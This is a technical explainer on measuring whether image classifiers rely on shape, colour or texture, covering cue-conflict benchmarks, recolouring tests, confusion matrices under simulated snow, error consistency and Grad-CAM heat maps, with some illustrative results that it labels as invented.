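Kim and colleagues question whether both cues are recognisable in the hybrids, because style transfer gives no control over how much of each cue ends up in the image. In one example, a keyboard with elephant texture, the keyboard is barely visible. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For the hybrids, it was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. If people can't agree on what a texture is, a network's failure to classify by it is weak evidence that the network ignores texture.

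They also object to restricting which answers count. Suppose a network's top three guesses for a hybrid are, in order, "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and the test considers only cats and dogs. The score then records "cat", although the network's real answer was "rabbit". Restricting the labels this way raised the average accuracy of many CNNs on the hybrids from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture.

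Their corrected procedure, REFINED-BIAS, doesn't mix cues. It uses 6,000 images from 20 classes, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. Each image shows only the shape or only the texture. The score uses the rank r of the correct label among all the labels the network knows:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

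If the right label comes first, second and tenth in three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and colour sensitivity. The separate sensitivities show how well a network uses each cue.

The new procedure changes some conclusions. ResNet-50's preference for texture falls from 0.77 to 0.49, which is practically no preference. Adversarially trained networks have a much stronger preference for shape than ordinary networks do on the old hybrids, but not on the new images. Storing a network's numbers with less precision makes it look more shape-driven on the hybrids, but on REFINED-BIAS it gets worse with both cues.

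REFINED-BIAS is a better measure of what a network can recognise, but it no longer tests which cue the network follows when shape and texture conflict. It shows which cue works better alone, and the result depends on how hard the chosen shape and texture classes are. Kim and colleagues also judge their benchmark partly by whether it gives the results they expected, for instance that adversarial training should favour neither cue. Colour has no separate score, so setting it against shape still requires a different test.

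### When colour and shape both give the answer

Simple drawn objects make it easy to separate colour from shape. Suppose a network trains only on red squares, green triangles and blue ellipses, labelled 1, 2 and 3. It can get every label right using colour or shape alone. If we then show it a blue square, an answer of 1 means it followed shape, and 3 means it followed colour.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran this test with four cues at once: colour, shape, size and orientation. All four predicted the label in training, and the test images contained every combination. If each of K cues has L values, there are Lᴷ combinations. The score for cue k is the average chance that the network's answer matches that cue:

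$$\text{score}_k = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{c} P(\text{answer} = c_k \mid c)$$

Here c runs over all the combinations, and cₖ is the value of cue k in each one.

A network that follows only colour scores 100% for colour and 1/L for every other cue, where L is the number of classes, because the other cues agree with colour only by chance. With three classes, 1/L is 33.3%.

A fully connected network, a small ResNet and a ViT all relied mainly on colour, scoring close to 100% for it with little variation over ten training runs each. The fully connected network and the ViT scored about 33.3% for the other cues, while the ResNet made slight use of them. Even when colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied more on size than on shape.

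Scimeca and colleagues think networks favour colour over shape because colour is simpler to learn. They looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even 273,000 weren't enough for orientation. Simple rules correspond to far more of a network's possible parameter settings than complicated rules do, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule. They also took networks that relied on shape, disturbed their parameters and retrained them. Larger disturbances shifted the networks further towards colour.

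Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, reached a similar result by looking inside the network. They drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on sets in which two of these cues predicted the label perfectly. They then trained a simple decoder to read each cue from the network's internal signals. When colour and shape both predicted the label, the decoder read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet but shape much less well. In two of AlexNet's layers, shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the decoder read shape better than texture. The order of cues was the same in ResNet-50. This method measures what a network represents, not how it would classify a blue square.

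In a separate experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on strings of ones and zeros that contained an easy cue, which was right 80% of the time, and a hard cue, which was right 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy cue. If networks trained on images behave the same way, they could prefer colour even where shape is more reliable.

These experiments probably exaggerate how much classifiers rely on colour in ordinary photographs. Each drawn object in the test by Scimeca and colleagues has one flat colour on a black background, so a single pixel of the object is enough to classify it. In photographs, cars come in many colours, and the colour of a fox's coat varies with the light.

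### Networks trained on photographs

A network trained on ImageNet seems to rely more on shape than on colour. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, used sets of three photographs: a probe, an object with the same shape but another colour, and an object with the same colour but another shape. In one set, the probe was a silver tuning fork and the other two objects were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. They recorded which of the two was closer to the probe in the features of Inception, a CNN.

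Inception matched by shape in 68% of cases on photographs from a psychology laboratory, which controlled object size and background, and in 97% on photographs from the web. Shape may not account for all of that 97%, because a black tuning fork also shares its small parts and material with a silver one. Ritter and colleagues also trained 15 copies of Inception from different random starting points. On the laboratory photographs, average shape preference rose from 45% at the start of training to 63% at the end. The copies differed noticeably in shape preference, although their accuracies were nearly identical.

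*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) warns that such results may look like a general shape bias only because the comparison left out texture. The warning is fair, but here we want to compare shape with colour. Together with those from the drawn objects, these results suggest that networks readily learn colour when it identifies the class, and that they mostly learn something else from ImageNet. So we have to test the particular model we care about, with the classes it will be used on.

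### Recolouring objects in photographs

The obvious test is to give a photographed object the colour of another class. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* recolours whole pictures by switching the colour channels, which turns strawberries blue and their leaves red. A network may then fail because the whole scene looks odd, so it's better to outline the object first, by hand or with a segmentation model, and recolour only the pixels inside.

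The test also needs objects whose colour helps identify them. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* describes an experiment by Tanaka and Presnell in which the right colour helped people recognise things like fruit but made little difference for things like airplanes. A red airplane is a poor test image because red doesn't suggest any other class. An orange and a lemon are a better pair, since they differ in colour and somewhat in shape but have similar peel. The peel matters because recolouring leaves texture unchanged. If a model still classifies a recoloured fox as a fox, the texture of its fur could be the reason, rather than its shape.

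To keep the pattern of light and dark, write Y for a pixel's grey value, calculated with the same weights as in the snow filter. If x is the original pixel and t the target colour, the new pixel is

$$x' = \frac{Y(x)}{Y(t)}\,t$$

The result has the hue and saturation of t but the grey value of x, as long as no channel goes above 1. For example, x could be an orange pixel of (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), with a grey value of 0.57, and t a lemon yellow of (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), with a grey value of 0.76. The formula then gives (0.68, 0.60, 0.15), which is closer to mustard than to lemon.

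So holding brightness fixed can make the colour implausible. One solution is to choose photographs in which the two fruits are about equally bright. Another is to use the real lemon yellow and add a control in which the orange becomes just as light but keeps its hue. Recolouring the red fox white raises the same problem, because turning its coat white mostly means brightening it. At fixed brightness the coat turns mid-grey, which suggests a grey fox rather than an Arctic fox.

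Suppose we run the test on photographs of oranges and get these made-up results:

| Colour given to the orange | Answers "orange" | Answers "lemon" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| Its own average orange | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| Blue | 70% | 6% | 24% |
| Lemon yellow | 50% | 42% | 8% |

Repainting the fruit in its own average colour shows that the editing itself does little harm. Painting it blue lowers accuracy by 22 points compared with that control, but few of the new errors are "lemon", so they come from the colour being unfamiliar rather than from the model matching it to another class. Painting it yellow raises "lemon" answers from 3% to 42%, which is good evidence that the model follows colour in many of these pictures. The model's shape preference is 50/92, or 54%, but the full row of results is more informative than this ratio.

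The background should stay the same in every version and shouldn't favour either class. We can check this by covering the fruit and seeing whether the model still labels the image "orange" because of the tree. We should also run the test in reverse, with lemons painted orange, in case the model is biased towards the label "orange". Following Kim and colleagues, we should let the model choose from all its labels and make sure that it can recognise the object without colour.

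In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) recoloured line drawings in small patches, covering anything from none to all of the object, to find the point at which an answer changes. They also included plain shapes, such as pentagons, that have no typical colour. They took the colours for familiar objects from the dataset introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025).

They asked vision-language models for the object's colour, not its name, so their results don't measure shape preference. When the drawings had no colour, four of the five models still named one for 15% to 25% of the familiar objects, presumably because they recognised the object and answered with its usual colour. Asking such a model "What colour is this?" is therefore a poor way to check that it noticed the recolouring.

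### Colour words in the wrong ink

A recent experiment compares how well a model identifies a written word and its ink colour, which resembles a test of shape against colour but mostly isn't one. It uses the Stroop task from psychology, in which people see a word such as "red" printed in blue and have to name the ink. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made 100 such images by pairing ten colour words with ten inks. In the 90 images where word and ink differed, CLIP picked the right word 97.8% of the time but the right ink only about 20% of the time.

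When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters into nonsense words, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink colour. The image still contained letter shapes, so the word's meaning had interfered with the earlier answers, rather than shape in general. A fox's outline doesn't spell the name of a colour, so these results are little help in predicting whether CLIP would follow the outline of a fox or the colour of its coat.

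They do show how much the wording of a question affects accuracy. Qwen2-VL, a model that writes its answers, named the ink colour correctly in 60% of mismatches when given a short question, but in only 31% when given a longer instruction that also said to ignore the word. Across nine other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. Anyone running a recolouring test on a vision-language model should therefore try several wordings before concluding that the model has a preference.

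### Preference and the loss in snow

Even a perfect cue-conflict test might not predict how well a model classifies snowy images, because snow doesn't create the same kind of conflict. Colouring an orange like a lemon adds strong evidence for the wrong class, while snow mostly makes the right colour fainter and also damages shape.

Imagine that a model adds up the evidence for each class and picks the class with the highest total. Models A and B both get 3 units of evidence from the shape of a fox, but A gets 4 from the fox's colour and B gets only 1. The background always gives 2.5 units to some wrong class. Suppose snow leaves 60% of the shape evidence and 50% of the colour evidence.

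| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, evidence for fox | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Colour points to another class | Follows colour (4 to 3) | Follows shape (3 to 1) |
| Snow, evidence for fox | 1.8 + 2 = 3.8 | 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 |
| Answer in snow | Right | Wrong |

Model A withstands snow that makes model B fail, even though A classifies by colour when shape and colour conflict and B classifies by shape. The two models use shape equally well, but A also uses colour, and enough of the colour evidence survives the snow to help.

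Real networks can also prefer shape without withstanding frost or fog any better. Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet alone made it prefer shape but hardly changed its corruption error in frost and fog. Adversarially trained networks tend to follow shape on the older hybrid images, yet the one Krishnamachari and colleagues tested did far worse in fog than an ordinary network.

To test which cue the model relies on in snow, we could add snow to the recoloured photographs. If "lemon" answers fell from 42% to 10% while "orange" answers held steady, the snow would have weakened the influence of colour more than that of shape and peel. If both fell, the model would be failing to recognise the fruit, which might not show up in the preference ratio alone.

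## Reading a confusion matrix for shape and colour errors

A classifier's wrong answers contain information that its accuracy leaves out. If a model labels a snowy lemon "lime", the label matches the lemon's shape but not its colour, while "banana" would match only the colour. A confusion matrix counts the model's answers in a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, so correct answers lie on the diagonal and errors lie off it.

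### The errors that snow adds

To measure the effect of snow, we can run the model on clean and snowy versions of the same images and build a confusion matrix for each. Dividing every row by its total turns the counts into percentages, such as the percentage of lemons labelled "lime". If we then subtract the clean matrix from the snowy one, the off-diagonal cells show the errors that snow added.

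Banana, lemon, cucumber and lime suit this test because they combine two shapes with two colours. Here are made-up results for 100 images of each, with the clean figure before the arrow and the snowy one after it:

| True class | "Banana" | "Lemon" | "Cucumber" | "Lime" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 94 → 74 | 3 → 6 | 2 → 17 | 1 → 3 |
| Lemon | 2 → 5 | 92 → 66 | 0 → 2 | 6 → 27 |
| Cucumber | 2 → 15 | 0 → 1 | 95 → 78 | 3 → 6 |
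| Lime | 1 → 2 | 7 → 24 | 2 → 6 | 90 → 68 |

Sorting the added errors by what the model got right gives:

| Added errors | Banana | Lemon | Cucumber | Lime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right shape, wrong colour | 15 | 21 | 13 | 17 | 66 |
| Right colour, wrong shape | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Snow adds 85 errors, and in 66 of them (78%) the predicted class has the right shape. Random wrong answers would put about a third of the errors in each row, so under snow this model's predictions preserved shape more often than colour. But lemons and limes also have similar peel, so texture rather than shape could produce the same errors.

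Subtracting one matrix from the other shows only the net change. The number of lemons labelled "lime" rises by 21, but perhaps 25 lemons gained that label in the snow and 4 others lost it. Since both matrices come from the same images, we can count the two kinds of change separately. If snow did not affect this confusion, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split of 25 to 4 would be very improbable.

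When a network's confusion matrix is subtracted from people's, some of the many cells will show big differences by chance. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* therefore tests each cell separately and divides the significance threshold by the number of cells. With 16 classes and 17 possible responses (people could also fail to answer), there are 272 cells, so a 5% threshold shrinks to about 0.02%.

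The same paper compares people and networks at equal accuracy, which meant showing people much noisier images. If the accuracies differed, the less accurate side would have more errors in almost every off-diagonal cell. When we compare two models in snow, we can likewise give the more robust model heavier snow until their accuracies match.

### Why a surviving cue may not be the one the model relies on

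Suppose a model uses colour to separate lemons from limes, which have nearly the same outline. Snow fades the colour, and the model starts to mix them up. Its errors keep the right shape because it depended on colour for this pair. A model that ignored colour would already confuse lemons and limes in clear weather, so snow would have fewer such errors to add:

| Invented model | Lemons labelled "lime", clean | In snow | Added |
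|---|---|---|---|
| Uses colour | 6% | 27% | 21 points |
| Ignores colour | 25% | 30% | 5 points |

If we used added errors to measure reliance, we would conclude that the first model relies more on shape, when the difference between the two models is that the first uses colour. The matrix shows which information was still available to the model when it failed. It doesn't show which cues the first example's model used on the 286 snowy images it still classified correctly, since either cue or both could have been enough. To measure reliance, we need a suppression test, such as comparing results on clean images, grey images, snowy images, and images that are both grey and snowy.

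Heavy snow can also shift an object's hue, as it did with the fox pixel. A lime-coloured pixel with red 0.5, green 0.7 and blue 0.2 has a hue of 84°. The ImageNet snow filter at severity 5, with a flake that adds 0.1, turns it into (0.99, 1.00, 0.83), a pale yellow with a hue of 62°. A model that classified by colour could therefore label this lime "lemon". The filter doesn't turn yellow into green, so lemons labelled "lime" are better evidence that colour was lost than limes labelled "lemon". It therefore helps to look at the two kinds of error separately before adding them up.

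The snow should also be light enough to leave some information intact. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020), networks tested on pictures with altered colours scored close to chance and confused many classes with one another. When a model is close to guessing, we can't learn much from its errors about which cue survived.

### From four classes to many

Most sets of classes don't divide neatly into two shapes and two colours, so we need to measure how much each pair of classes differs in colour and in shape. For colour, we cut the objects out of the clean photographs, make a histogram of hue and saturation for each class, and measure how much the two histograms overlap. For shape, we scale the outlines to the same size, line them up, and measure how much the two silhouettes overlap. In both cases, less overlap means a greater distance between the classes.

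Each measure gives a matrix with the same rows and columns as the confusion matrix. If snow leaves shape intact, the added errors should fall mostly between classes with similar outlines, so they should correlate negatively with shape distance. The correlation must exclude the diagonal, because it contains the correct answers.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, used a similar calculation to compare people with networks on ten breeds of dog. They removed the diagonals from the two confusion matrices and correlated the remaining entries. People and networks made largely different errors on blurred and noisy images. Dodge and Karam warn that the correlation may be unreliable at low distortion, when there are few errors to compare. Light snow would also cause few errors, so the correlation could be unreliable there too.

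A standard significance test for a correlation assumes that the cells are independent. They aren't, because a class with an unusual shape, such as pineapple, affects every cell in its row and column. A permutation test avoids this assumption by repeatedly shuffling the class names of the error matrix, moving each row together with its column, and recalculating the correlation each time. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a correlation at least as strongly negative as the real one.

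The fruit example is too small for this test. Four classes have only 24 possible orders, and eight of these keep the two long objects paired and the two round ones paired. If shape distance is only "same" or "different", the p-value can't fall below a third, however clear the pattern.

Shape and colour distances often go together, since two similar animals may have similar coats. A partial correlation removes the part of the relationship that colour could explain. If D is the added errors, S shape distance and C colour distance, it is

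$$r_{DS\cdot C} = \frac{r_{DS} - r_{DC}\,r_{SC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{DC}^2)(1-r_{SC}^2)}}$$

Suppose errors correlate at −0.5 with shape distance and −0.4 with colour distance, and the two distances correlate with each other at 0.6. The partial correlation, which controls for the other distance, is −0.35 for shape and −0.14 for colour. The raw correlations are similar, but most of the apparent effect of colour comes from its overlap with shape. The permutation test still works if we shuffle only the error matrix. We can add a third matrix for texture or background in the same way.

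### Why CIFAR-10 is a poor choice

CIFAR-10's classes hardly separate shape from colour, although its ten-by-ten matrix is easy to read. Airplanes and ships both tend to appear against blue, so a model that labels a snowy airplane "ship" might have relied on the background colour or on the long, pale body. Deer and horses share a body shape, a brown coat and often a grassy background. Cars and trucks come in every colour, so no paint colour is typical of either class. No two classes have the same shape but reliably different colours, as lemons and limes do.

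Confusion matrices for CIFAR-10 can also make different systems look alike. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) found that, across all the test images, the matrices of its three best networks closely resembled people's. Differences appeared when it grouped the images by how difficult people found them. On the easiest images, people made almost no errors and the networks made some, but the networks did better on harder images.

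Fruit, vegetables and closely related birds would be better material. ImageNet has classes for banana, lemon and cucumber but none for lime, so an ordinary ImageNet classifier can't be used for the four-class test without further training. CLIP can, because it accepts any list of labels.

### When snow suggests a class

Some errors in snow come from the snow itself rather than from the object's shape or colour. Most training photographs of snowplows contain snow, so a model may treat snow as evidence for "snowplow". Wrong answers from many unrelated rows of the matrix then fall in the "snowplow" column.

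In *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues found errors of this kind in real photographs of vehicles and other road objects in snow. Their ImageNet-trained VGG16 labelled a motor scooter as "snowmobile" and both a car wheel and a traffic light as "snowplow".

They then changed how the network processes snow. A simple layer multiplies its incoming signal k by a matrix of weights W to produce an outgoing signal v. If k\* is the signal that comes in from a patch of snow and v\* the signal that goes out for a patch of road, the aim is a small change to the weights so that

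$$W' k^* = v^*$$

Later layers then receive roughly the same signal for snow as for asphalt. Santurkar and colleagues calculated the change using one photograph of a police van, after replacing the road with a snow texture. The change made the network more accurate on several other classes in snow, including the scooter, wheel and traffic light above. Ordinary further training on the same picture did not help.

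This is stronger evidence than a full "snowplow" column, because changing the response to snow corrected the errors. But the edit also added the signal for road when it removed the signal for snow, and the same researchers found that ImageNet classifiers use the road to recognise race cars. Some of the gain could therefore come from the added road signal. Mapping snow to something neutral, such as bare soil, would help separate the two effects.

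The edit only slightly reduced accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer images classified correctly. The network evidently didn't need snow to recognise most of what was in those pictures, even though snow could mislead it in other images.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a better-known example, a classifier for wolves and huskies. Its creators trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

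"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, to test whether people would notice. 27 graduate students saw ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". Ten students trusted the classifier, and only 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each picture had influenced the prediction, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss a background cue, but it doesn't show that normally trained networks use snow to recognise wolves.

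A confusion matrix also would not have shown that the classifier relied on snow, because one error in each direction looks like an ordinary mix-up between two similar animals. Splitting each row into pictures with and without snow would have revealed it, because any husky labelled "wolf" would be in the snowy group. Adding simulated snow to every picture might also reveal it, by causing the classifier to label many huskies "wolf" but few wolves "husky".

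The red fox example has the same ambiguity. If the model labels a red fox in snow "Arctic fox", it may have recognised the fox's shape but not its colour, or it may have learned to associate snow with Arctic foxes. The label "grey fox" would be easier to interpret, because grey foxes aren't especially associated with snow.

A test across all of ImageNet can count how many of the errors added by snow are predictions of classes whose training photographs usually contain snow. Fog strong enough to cause the same loss of accuracy provides a comparison. If these classes account for 12% of the added errors in snow and 1% in fog, the snow itself is probably causing the classifier to predict them.

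### When most answers fall into a few classes

A column can also fill up for reasons unrelated to snow. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested three ImageNet-trained CNNs and human volunteers on 12 kinds of distortion, using 16 everyday classes. As the distortion got stronger, the networks assigned more and more images to a few classes. ResNet-152 labelled nearly every image with strong noise "bottle", and it mostly chose "dog" or "bird" when the waves that make up the picture were shifted. People still spread their answers fairly evenly across the classes.

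The researchers measured this with the entropy of the answers. If pᵢ is the share of all answers that go to class i, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of a model's answers is 4 bits if all 16 classes get equal shares, and 0 if one class gets every answer. A model that answers "bottle" half the time and spreads its other answers evenly over the remaining 15 classes has an entropy of 2.95 bits.

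The class a network predicts too often depends on the network as well as the distortion. At one noise level in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, AlexNet answered "bottle" 92% of the time and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" 62.5% of the time. These weren't simply the most common classes in the training set. Lowering the contrast, which is one effect of fog, also concentrated the networks' answers, but converting the images to greyscale did not. Dodge and Karam found the same pattern with dog breeds, where networks put most of the heavily distorted images into one or two of the ten classes.

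The effect is weaker in bad weather than under noise, at least for CLIP. *Uniformity First* (2025) reports the share of ImageNet-C images that a CLIP vision transformer assigned to the class it predicted most often. If the predictions were spread evenly across the 1,000 classes, each class would get 0.1% of the images.

| Corruption | Share in the most common class |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.7% |
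| Fog | 2.9% |
| Frost | 5.6% |
| Snow | 7.0% |
| Shot noise | 18.9% |
| Impulse noise | 24.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 24.5% |

In snow, the classifier predicted one class about 70 times as often as it would have if its predictions were spread evenly across classes. This is enough to distort a comparison of shape and colour errors, because some classes resemble the overpredicted class in shape or colour, and errors between them will seem to come from that resemblance. Predictions also concentrate on a few classes in small datasets. *Panda* (2025) shows that some CIFAR-10-C classes get far more than their share of predictions, although every class has the same number of images.

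*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) uses medical imaging to explain why a classifier may give several classes the same label. A network represents each picture as a point, and pictures of the same class form a cluster. A change in the images can make clusters merge while the boundaries between classes stay where they were, so points from several classes end up on the same side of a boundary. Some test-time adaptation methods then worsen this by training the network to be more confident in its current answers, which tightens the wrong groups until every picture gets the same label. The paper's method counters this collapse by giving each predicted class equal weight in that training. Anyone who adapts a model before building a confusion matrix should check that the adaptation itself hasn't caused a collapse.

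### Correcting for favourite classes

The simplest correction is to subtract each column's average. Suppose snow adds 12 wrong "banana" answers per 100 lemons, 25 per 100 cucumbers and 11 per 100 limes. The column's average is 16, so cucumbers, which are shaped like bananas, get nine more "banana" answers than average, and lemons, which are yellow like bananas, get four fewer. The corrected column therefore suggests that shape survived the snow, although the uncorrected 12 for lemons could look like evidence that colour did.

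The column averages are worth reporting separately, because subtracting them also removes any effect of snow as evidence for a class. If the network often predicts "snowplow" in snow but not under noise or in fog, it is probably treating snow as evidence of a snowplow. A class such as "bottle" that it predicts often under several corruptions is probably its default whenever the image is poor.

Part of a collapse can come from the way researchers group the labels. Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels in each everyday class. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a network that gave every label the same probability would answer "dog". Summing may have contributed to the "dog" and "bird" answers, though it is less likely to explain "bottle". Li and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the probabilities within each class.

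Forcing the model to spread its answers is a poor solution. Geirhos and colleagues flattened ResNet-50's probabilities enough to match the entropy of people's answers, then drew the network's answers at random from them. At one level of noise, this pushed its accuracy below 10%, while people scored 75%. Training on distorted images worked much better, and kept the entropy near 4 bits even in conditions where accuracy was low. But testing a network trained on snow can't show why an ordinary network withstands it. It is better here to use milder snow, where the answers are still fairly evenly spread, and correct for any remaining imbalance.

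More recent work has measured how one-sided the confusions are. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, reanalysed the answers from the 2018 experiments. If Cᵢⱼ is the share of class i labelled j, a pair of classes is asymmetric when Cᵢⱼ and Cⱼᵢ differ. They calculated how many pairs were asymmetric and how large the difference was in those pairs:

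| | Asymmetric pairs | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 0.042 |
| Networks | 54% | 0.141 |

People's errors were slightly asymmetric for many pairs, while the networks had fewer asymmetric pairs but much larger differences. Fifteen newer models, including vision transformers, also scored higher than people on a separate measure of overall asymmetry. Training on distortions lowered the networks' average difference to 0.03 or less but didn't make their errors as widely spread as people's. The 71% figure may be slightly inflated, because Caglar and colleagues count any difference, however small, so one careless click can make a pair asymmetric.

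### Whether two models fail on the same images

Two models can have identical confusion matrices and still fail on different images. For example, each might label 20 of 100 snowy lemons "lime", with no lemon mislabelled by both. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to detect this. It compares whether the models are right or wrong on each image, regardless of which wrong label they give.

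Two accurate models will agree on many images by chance, because both are usually right. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

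Suppose model A is right on 90% of 1,000 images and model B on 80%, and they agree on 84%:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 770 | 130 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

The expected agreement by chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so κ is (0.84 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.38. The models share 70 errors, whereas independent models would share about 20.

Error consistency (κ) can be used to compare a colour-trained network with an otherwise identical network trained only on greyscale pictures. *What's color got to do with it?* found that two such networks can be about equally accurate at deep face recognition, but they may still fail on different faces, which κ would reveal. To apply this to snow, a tester can give the colour network snowy images and the greyscale network grey copies with the same flakes. If the two fail on mostly the same images, having colour makes little difference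 to which snowy images the first network gets wrong.

CNNs tend to make similar errors anyway, so we need a baseline for judging whether two networks' errors are "mostly the same". Geirhos and colleagues measured a κ of 0.79 between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, despite their quite different designs. On hybrid images with conflicting shape and texture, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. A sensible baseline is the κ between two colour networks trained from different random starting points. If that baseline is 0.65 in snow, a κ of 0.60 between the colour network and its grey twin means colour has little effect on which images fail, while a κ of 0.35 means it has a real effect.

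A high κ doesn't prove that two networks use the same cues. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. Two networks with different strategies may fail on the same picture because a thick streak of snow covers the lemon.

Unequal accuracies make κ harder to interpret. In the example above, it can't exceed 0.62, even if B gets wrong every image that A gets wrong. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain κ by imagining that one model copies some of the other's right and wrong answers and produces the rest independently. If the accuracies are equal, κ is the share copied. If they differ, and a is the accuracy of the model being copied, their formula reduces to

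$$p_{\text{copy}} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{2a(1-a)}$$

The same κ of 0.38 would result whether B copied 56% of its answers from A or A copied 31% of its answers from B. It is therefore best to choose a snow severity at which the colour network and its twin are about equally accurate.

Klein and colleagues also found that κ is noisy. Even with 400 images, a 95% confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide. Many published differences between networks were too small to trust, although the gap between people and networks remained reliable. They recommend using at least 1,000 images, aiming for an accuracy of around 75% and no more than 90%, and reporting a confidence interval for every κ. Resampling the images gives this interval, as in the test of colour under snow.

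## Looking at what the model responds to

Visual checks are meant to show which parts of a picture a model relies on, which accuracy figures and confusion matrices don't show. The simplest check is to put four versions of a picture side by side: clean, snowy, grey and edge-only. An edge detector, a short program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces the edge-only version. In the snowy version of the red fox, a person might still see the body, the tail and a pale orange coat. It also helps to run the edge detector on the snowy picture. If it traces the flakes but loses the fox's back, the snow has damaged the outline in that picture.

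Comparing images side by side is a good way to catch a badly made test image, but it's weak evidence about what the model responds to. Yin and colleagues put ImageNet pictures through a severe high-pass filter, which keeps only the finest detail. The filtered pictures look almost blank, and the researchers had to rescale the pixel values to make the detail visible in print. Networks trained and tested on the filtered pictures still classified more than 50% of them correctly.

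Yin and colleagues trained their networks only on this faint detail, so ordinary networks may not use it. But a model may still use cues that we can't see in the snow, and it may not use the fox's outline, even though we can.

### How a heat map works

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that raised the score of a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the most popular methods for CNNs. It usually starts from the last convolutional layer, where each channel k is a coarse grid of signals A, 14 by 14 in the VGG-16 network. The method then takes four steps:

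1. Choose a class c, such as "red fox", and calculate how much its score y would change if each signal in the grid rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradients.
2. Average the gradients over the Z positions in each channel's grid, which gives the channel a single weight α.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels up, and set negative totals to zero.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and lay it over the picture as colours.

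In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The sum in step 3 discards each channel's contribution, which we need to tell whether a network relies on shape or colour. Suppose that, at the fox's head, a channel for pointed ears adds 2.0 to the map and a channel for orange fur adds 0.2. In a second network, the ears add 0.2 and the fur adds 2.0. Both maps show 2.2 at the head, though the first network relies mainly on shape there and the second mainly on colour.

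Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their map for "tiger cat" shows where the cat is, but it doesn't make clear why the network predicted that kind of cat.

### Comparing clean and snowy maps

We can see what snow changes by comparing a map for the clean picture with one for its snowy copy. Both maps must be for the same class. If the model classifies the snowy fox as "Arctic fox", a map for that label isn't comparable with the clean map for "red fox". Both maps should also use the same colour scale, because software often scales the colours of each map to that map's own maximum, which hides a response that has weakened everywhere.

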